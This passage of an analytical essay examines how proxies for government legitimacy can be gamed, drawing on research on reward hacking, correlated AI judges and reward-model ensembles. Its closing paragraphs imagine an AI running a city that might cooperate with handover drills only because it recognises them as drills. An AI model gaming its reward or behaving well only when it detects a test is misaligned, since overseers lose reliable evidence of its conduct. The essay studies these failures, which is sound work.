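Because answers can differ between languages, a researcher can check the simulated citizen by asking it the same questions in several languages, with models from several countries, and treating large gaps between the answers as a warning. But the gaps don't show which answer is right. An informed Chinese citizen may have good reasons to see her government differently from an English-speaking journalist, and the English training text has its own slants. If all the models agree, that may be because they were trained on the same sources.

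A stronger check is to compare the simulation with real people who have become better informed. For example, a model of what informed students would think should be able to predict, from the first answers of Chen and Yang's students, how much reading uncensored news would lower their trust in the central government. Jang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on ordinary changes of opinion, and their agents failed it. Testing the models properly on beliefs that a state has instilled would require governments to allow more experiments like Chen and Yang's in Beijing.

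Estimates of idealised preferences cannot be checked against real cases, because no one has ever known everything or reflected without error. A governing system could report that 90 per cent of its citizens would endorse it after perfect reflection, and no survey, experiment or election result could show that the figure was wrong.

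## Combining measures and limiting what depends on them

Every measure that people can check has some weakness a government could exploit, but the weaknesses differ. Propaganda can make people like a minister more, but it doesn't reduce the number of infant deaths, and bribing a statistician doesn't make the minister better liked. A score that combines several flawed measures may therefore be harder to manipulate than any one of them.

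### Half approval, half outcomes

The government in the original example did best by spending all 100 units of its effort on persuasion. Suppose approval follows the same formula as before but now makes up only half of the score. The other half is an outcome index that starts at 20 and rises by 0.4 points for each unit spent on services (*s*) and by 0.3 for each unit spent on tampering with the statistics (*t*). With *p* for persuasion, the score is

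$$\tfrac{1}{2}(40 + 0.1s + 0.3p) + \tfrac{1}{2}(20 + 0.4s + 0.3t) = 30 + 0.25s + 0.15p + 0.15t.$$

A government now scores highest by governing well. It scores 55 if it puts everything into services and 45 if it puts everything into persuasion or tampering, because services raise both halves of the score while persuasion and tampering each raise only one. The outcome index alone would also have favoured services, but tampering would have overtaken them once it yielded more than 0.4 points a unit, compared with 0.5 in the combined score.

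This margin can disappear if one way of cheating becomes much more effective. Suppose better technology doubles the effect of persuasion to 0.6 points of approval per unit. Each unit of persuasion then adds 0.30 to the combined score, compared with 0.25 for services, so the government goes back to spending everything on persuasion. It ends up with 100 per cent approval, no services and a score of 60. The designers could fix this by cutting approval's weight from half to below 44 per cent, but they would have to cut it again whenever persuasion became more effective.

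The gain also disappears if a single trick raises both halves of the measure. False statistics, such as an inflated turnout figure, may also make people think better of the government. At the original yields, tampering raises the combined score more than services do if each unit of tampering also adds more than 0.2 points to approval. Manheim (2023) makes the same point about schools in *Building less-flawed metrics*. Testing more subjects gives a fuller picture of what pupils know, but it doesn't prevent cheating if they can cheat on every test.

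Designers could also score the government on whichever of the two measures is lower. Even with persuasion at its doubled yield, the best policy is then about 89 units of services and 11 of persuasion, because raising approval above the outcome index adds nothing to the score. But this result depends on how the measures are scaled. If the outcome index started at 60 instead of 20, the best policy would include only 44 units of services. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a related method for AI, which trains a system against a set of plausible proxies instead of one.

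### When a proxy can't be gamed

The combined score can mislead even at the original yields, where spending on services raises it most per unit. A government that spends 50 units on services and wastes the rest scores 42.5. If it cuts services to 40 and spends the other 60 on persuasion, its score rises to 49, although its residents are worse off.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy "hackable" if this can happen. Write $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for what a policy $\pi$ is expected to achieve by the standard people care about, and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for its expected score. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

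$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi').$$

Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, in which rewards depend only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the system can adjust its policy slightly in any direction (formally, that the set of available policies contains an open set). Under these conditions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true standard does, or if one of the two ranks them all equally.

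The proof is geometric. A policy's expected score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so policies with equal scores lie on a flat surface, like points of equal height on a tilted board. If the true standard corresponds to a board tilted in a different direction, the score and the standard must rank some pair of policies differently, even within a very small region, so considering only policies that already score well doesn't prevent disagreement.

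Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of possible policies is finite, some useful, unhackable proxy always exists, provided at least two of the policies differ in what they do. Suppose the government could only put all its effort into services, persuasion or tampering, or waste it all. At the original yields, the combined score would never rank a worse option above a better one, but it would if the yield of persuasion doubled.

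The theorem shows that a bad trade exists, not that anyone will find it. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it counts policies that an optimizer would be unlikely to reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) has a looser definition, which starts from a proxy that correlates with the true standard under some ordinary base policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes it, such a proxy is hackable if

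$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

that is, if the policy with the best score is worse for people than the base policy. Take a base of 60 units of services, 20 of persuasion and 20 of waste. The combined score passes this test at the original yields, because the best-scoring policy is all services, and fails it once persuasion doubles. This seems the more useful test for a government, though applying it requires knowing how good persuasion has become.

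### Ten judges worth three and a half

Machine-learning researchers have tried combining measures to make them harder for an optimizer to exploit. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices to predict which answers they will like. The language model may then learn to give answers that the reward model overrates. Averaging the scores of several reward models should help if they overrate different answers.

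Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested groups of five reward models. In one task, a system wrote many summaries of a text and kept the one with the highest reward. When the system used a single reward model, a larger model rated the chosen summary above an ordinary one 85.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.3 per cent with five reward models that shared their early training and 90 per cent with five trained separately from the start. Averaging the five scores generally worked better than taking the lowest.

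But some exploits worked on all five reward models. A chat assistant trained on the average reward wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8 per cent in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. The reward models had all learned the same mild human preferences, and the optimizer amplified them far beyond what people had asked for.

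Newer and more accurate models have this problem too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges pick the better of two answers. The judges were five small, freely available models, each prompted in two ways. The average correlation between their errors was 0.206. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, they carry about as much independent evidence as

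$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5$$

independent judges. Recruiting more of the same kind wouldn't help much, since the figure can never exceed $1/\bar\rho$, or about 4.9.

Three leading models from different companies were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and together provided only as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models share more of their errors, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors between two different kinds of AI judge. Hossain and colleagues added five weak models to six strong ones, which raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and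 the accuracy of the majority vote from 90 to 91.5 per cent. The three leading models alone were still more accurate, at 93.3 per cent, so a panel chosen for independence can lose too much accuracy.

Approval polls, list experiments, deliberative polls and simulations of informed citizens all depend on people who went to the government's schools, or on text that the government may have written. Adding a fifth survey to a combination of these four would probably contribute less than adding one measure of a different kind, such as emigration.

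### Disagreement as an alarm

Disagreement between measures can also warn that one of them may be wrong, as when Chinese monitoring stations reported cleaner air but satellites showed no change. In 2004–05, English hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients said so in a survey, according to Bevan and Hood.

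An alarm that goes off whenever approval exceeds the outcome index by more than 20 points would improve the result in the 100-unit example. With persuasion at its doubled yield, the government could no longer spend everything on persuasion, because the gap would be 80 points. The best it could do without setting off the alarm would be to spend 67 units on services and 33 on persuasion. But if the yield of tampering doubled as well, it could spend 50 units on persuasion and 50 on tampering. Approval would then be 70 and the index 50, so the alarm wouldn't go off, even though residents would get no services.

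Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that this limit is general. Suppose every judge gives a policy 70 points. Its true quality may be 70, or it may be 50 with every judge 20 points too generous. The scores are the same either way, so analyzing them can't distinguish the two cases. Disagreement reveals only the errors that judges don't share. Finding a shared error requires an outside anchor, preferably two that work in different ways, because noise in a single anchor looks just like an error that all the judges share. Satellites provide such an anchor for air quality, but it is hard to think of one for approval.

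Measures may also disagree when nobody has manipulated them. The honest occupying army, for instance, would have excellent outcomes and terrible approval, and both figures would be right. So a disagreement should prompt an investigation rather than a penalty, which requires somebody who wants to investigate. Bevan and Hood found that nobody systematically audited the English waiting times, although the organisations being assessed supplied much of the data. They suggest a cynical reading, that ministers preferred not to look. In the Soviet Union, officials who supervised factories often knowingly accepted false reports because their own superiors judged them by the same numbers.

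### Audits, pass marks and delay

Random audits can be done without any sign of a problem. When inspectors made spot checks at 41 English hospital trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Brazil audits how randomly chosen municipalities use federal money, and Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, estimate that a past audit reduces later corruption by 8 per cent. They attribute most of the effect to officials' fear of consequences other than losing elections. The reduction is useful but modest, and it might be smaller for a national government that controls its own prosecutors. Audits also can't detect whether a government has shaped people's sincere beliefs, because they only check records.

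A pass mark reduces the pressure to cheat by giving no credit for a higher score. Suppose the combined score has a pass mark of 50 and each unit of persuasion now adds twice as much to the score as it used to. A government with 80 units of services passes, but so does one with 67 units of persuasion and no services, which means the pass mark doesn't stop a determined propagandist. In a contest for the highest score, however, a government that provides only services gets 55 and loses to a propagandist with 60, while under a pass mark it can survive without copying the propagandist.

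A pass mark gives nobody a reason to do better than the mark, and it gives everyone just below it a strong reason to fiddle their figures. English ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Investigators found signs that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times, some of which bunched suspiciously at eight minutes. Chinese cities' pollution readings similarly bunched just under the limit for a blue-sky day.

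One could also limit how many policies an optimizer may try before it picks the highest-scoring one. Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overstatement in the winner's score, apart from any constant bias, is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\log K}$, where *K* is the number of candidates. This bound changes slowly with *K*, so lowering it substantially requires a strict limit. Halving it for a system that tries 1,000 policies would mean allowing only about six.

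Making a reward depend on a second poll, some time after the first, helps against persuasion that fades. If approval faded as the chatbots' effect did in the British experiments, to roughly 40 per cent of its initial size after a month, the doubled yield of 0.6 would shrink to 0.24, or 0.12 in the combined score, and services would again yield the most. Waiting also gives auditors time to finish. But the government could repeat its campaign just before the second poll, so the date would have to be a surprise. Delay also doesn't help against lasting persuasion, such as through new school textbooks, and as Manheim notes, late rewards motivate people less.

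### Secret indicators

Hiding which indicators will count may push a government to work on all of them, just as students who don't know what will be on an exam have to study the whole syllabus. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse when this works. In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer doesn't. If the employer announces fixed rates of pay for the results of each task, at least some workers will neglect one task altogether. If the employer instead tosses a coin after the work is done to decide which task earns more, a cautious worker will divide their effort to avoid a bad result either way.

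Cautious workers want higher pay for bearing the uncertainty, and Ederer and colleagues prove that open rules do better if the worker isn't cautious enough. This matters for AI because a system that only maximises its expected score isn't cautious at all. If a coin toss decides whether approval or the outcome index counts, the expected score is the half-and-half average from the example, so the system will behave as it would if that average were public.

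Secrecy also removes the pressure that comes from publicity. All four UK countries had the eight-minute ambulance target, but only England included it in a published ranking. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that only England met it. The altered response times exaggerate England's success, but the other countries missed the target by wide margins. Bevan and Hamblin also describe an experiment in Wisconsin, in which hospitals made significantly greater efforts to improve after researchers published a report on their quality than after managers received it privately. The public report didn't change the hospitals' market shares, so managers apparently acted out of concern for their reputations.

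If a legitimacy measure is secret, citizens also can't hold a government to the standards it is judged by, or tell whether the evaluators picked flattering indicators afterwards. Bevan and Hood suggest a sensible compromise in which the rules are open "in process and in retrospect but not in real time". For example, evaluators could publish a list of 100 indicators in January, draw ten by public lottery in December and release all the data. Nobody could leak the selection before the draw because it wouldn't exist yet. However, scores from different years would be hard to compare, and a government could still raise its score with a trick that improved all 100 indicators.

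### Discounting approval where opinion isn't free

Evaluators could rate the conditions in which people formed their approval instead of correcting the approval figure. A rating of 80 per cent means more in a country where newspapers attack the government, opposition parties can campaign and voters can remove their rulers. Even limited criticism seems to help. Bevan and Hood note that public criticism in the Soviet media somewhat restrained managers who gamed their targets, though criticising managers was much safer than criticising the party leadership.

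Suppose evaluators score these conditions from 0 to 1, and a country with 80 per cent approval gets 0.3. Multiplying the two gives 24 per cent, but this counts every doubtful supporter as an opponent when we don't know what they think. If only 30 per cent of the answers are informative, real support could be anywhere from 24 to 94 per cent. That range is fair to the government but so wide that it is almost useless for ranking it.

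Evaluators could instead shift weight from approval to outcomes. In the combined score, a rating of 0.3 would reduce approval's weight from 50 to 15 per cent. Services would then earn 0.355 points per unit and persuasion only 0.09, even with its yield doubled. But this gives an unpopular government a reason to close newspapers. A government with 40 per cent approval and an outcome index of 60 scores 50 if its press is completely free and 57 if its rating for conditions falls to 0.3. To prevent this, evaluators would have to lower the score directly for poor conditions, which would give the government a reason to manipulate the rating.

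Most such ratings depend on experts. V-Dem surveys academics, and Freedom House, which has long received much of its money from the American government, uses analysts and advisers. Experts can share errors just as AI judges do, especially if they read the same news. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that experts' ratings showed democracy declining around the world, but that things anyone can count, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little change. The experts may have become gloomier, or governments may have found subtler ways to weaken democracy that the counts miss. Governments can also pressure the organisation that publishes a rating. The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* ranking in 2021, after investigators found that staff under pressure had altered data, including to improve China's position.

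Governments can stage the conditions too. China has eight minor parties, all of which accept the Communist Party's leadership. In Russia, Dmitry Medvedev replaced Vladimir Putin as president in 2008, but Putin became prime minister and took the presidency back four years later. Both governments would have earned credit under a rating that counted parties or changes of president.

An actual election defeat is much harder to stage, because the government has to give up some power to do it. Some political scientists therefore don't classify a country as a democracy until its rulers have lost an election and left office. Under this rule, Botswana didn't qualify for decades, although its elections looked reasonably fair, because the same party had won every one since independence in 1966. The party lost in 2024 and handed over power peacefully. The rule is hard to game, but it can lead researchers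 to classify a country as a democracy very late, and it can't distinguish a government that people are unable to remove from one they haven't wanted to remove.

If an AI system ran a city, residents could test whether it would give up control without waiting for an election. They could hold drills in which human officials replaced it for a month chosen at random, and check that the water stayed on and the records were complete. A system that recognised a drill might cooperate only because it expected to be back in a month. Ratings of press freedom would also miss much of the system's influence, because residents might hear about the waterworks mainly from the system's chatbot at the benefits office, even if every newspaper in the city were free.
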